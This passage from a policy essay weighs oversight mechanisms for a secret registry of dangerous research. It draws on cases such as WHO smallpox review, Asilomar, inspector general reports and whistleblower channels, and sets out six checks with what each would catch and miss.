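Such countries may respond by withholding cooperation. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu with the World Health Organization (WHO), complaining that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011 WHO members agreed on a framework that links the sharing of flu viruses to access to vaccines and other benefits. A registry might need a similar bargain. The custodian could pay for specialists whom a region's governments choose jointly, and guarantee every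 member protective advice whether or not its nationals read the entries. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that a country might lose its vote if it won't promise to accept the result.

### Steinbruner's authority for dangerous research

According to Brickley, in *Science police needed?*, John Steinbruner, an arms-control specialist at the University of Maryland, called in the early 2000s for mandatory oversight of inherently dangerous biomedical work. An international body of scientists and public representatives would decide in advance whether to authorize research that could have grave social consequences. He and his colleagues later divided the task among local, national and international committees, and sent only the most dangerous projects to the international one.

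He put the idea to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the World Medical Association and a conference on bioterrorism in London. Scientists usually reacted badly, and Brickley notes that they were criticizing even voluntary limits on publishing dangerous results. They had some reason to worry, because a committee that approves research in advance can delay a vaccine or favour its members' ideas. It would probably also refuse some good projects that nobody outside would ever hear of, and it would not review the work of secret weapons laboratories, which would not apply.

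The usual alternative is for scientists to restrain themselves. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause work on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in California the following February, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. Bostrom and colleagues cite this as a success in avoiding unilateral action. But nearly all the participants were scientists, and the Soviet Union was then starting a secret biological weapons programme that no such agreement could bind.

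A body rather like Steinbruner's does exist for smallpox. Since 1999 a WHO committee with members from every region has reviewed research on the two declared stocks of live virus, held in laboratories in the United States and Russia. WHO teams inspect both laboratories. The committee has allowed work on tests, drugs and vaccines for more than two decades, so requiring advance approval need not stop research. But it oversees only declared stocks, and in 2014 workers at a government site near Washington found forgotten vials of the virus in a storeroom. Many countries without stocks have pressed for the virus to be destroyed at the World Health Assembly, where each member has one vote, but they have not been able to force it. The United States and Russia wanted to keep the virus, and the assembly has repeatedly put off a final date.

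### Six checks and their record

No check on a custodian catches everything, so a registry would need several. Each of the following would catch some failures and miss others.

| Check | What it could catch | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules and statistics | Backlogs, missed deadlines, growth in the number of entries | A false or badly written entry |
| Cleared legislative committee | Illegal use, neglect, an overreaching custodian | Anything nobody mentions to its members |
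| Inspector with full access | Broken rules and false records | Bad rules that staff follow correctly |
| Lay members | Assumptions and value judgements that specialists share | Technical mistakes |
| Seats by region | Favouritism towards the host country | Problems that members lack the expertise to recognize |
| Protected complaints | Abuse that a reader or member of staff has seen | Abuse that nobody sees or dares to report |

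The American report on software flaws leaves out the number kept secret, which limits its usefulness. A law creating a registry should therefore name the figures that the custodian must publish.

The Senate committee has done better than it did in the wiretapping affair. Its staff later reviewed millions of pages of CIA records on the interrogation of terrorism suspects, and in 2014 the committee published a summary of its findings, accusing the agency of misleading Congress and the White House. The CIA's own inspector general found that agency employees had improperly searched the committee's computer files during that work. A registry's overseers should therefore hold their own copy of the access log, on computers that the custodian does not run.

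An inspector who can read the underlying files can find errors that judges miss. A secret American court let the FBI wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, and renewed its permission three times. The judges heard only the government's side. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, who had access to the files, reported 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications. But an inspector is vulnerable if the executive can dismiss them. In January 2025 President Trump removed about 17 inspectors general at once. A federal judge ruled that September that the president had broken the law, but did not reinstate the inspectors. A registry's inspector would be safer with a fixed term that only the legislature can end early.

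Lay people have judged dangerous research before. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a panel of local residents whether Harvard should be allowed to do recombinant DNA experiments. The residents spent months questioning scientists on both sides, then unanimously recommended letting the work proceed with some safeguards beyond the federal ones. They succeeded partly because they could hear opposing experts, which a registry could arrange for a few cleared lay members. But the panel's neighbours could also follow the debate in the newspapers, and a secret panel would lack that support.

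Allotting seats by region has mostly helped make decisions acceptable to many countries. The OPCW's council, whose seats are allotted this way, agreed to add Novichoks to the treaty's lists. There is little evidence that regional members investigate their own organization well, since the OPCW's confidentiality commission is known to have practised only on a mock dispute. At the IAEA, a broad board has also led to frequent leaks.

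Complaint channels often fail because people don't trust them. When a Senate committee looked into whether officials had pressed analysts to distort intelligence on Iraq, its interviewer told Richard Kerr, a former intelligence official, that nobody who felt pressured could be found. "Maybe they are wiser than to come talk to you," Kerr replied. In 2019 an intelligence officer used the official channel to complain about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting head of the intelligence agencies kept it from Congress until after its existence had become public. Trump dismissed the inspector general in April 2020.

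The designers of a registry could learn from both cases. A reader who thinks an entry is wrong, or that somebody is misusing it, should be able to discuss it with a cleared lawyer and send a complaint to the inspector without going through the custodian. The inspector should have a fixed time to answer. If the inspector misses the deadline, the complaint should go automatically to the legislative committee, so that no official can end the matter by ignoring it.
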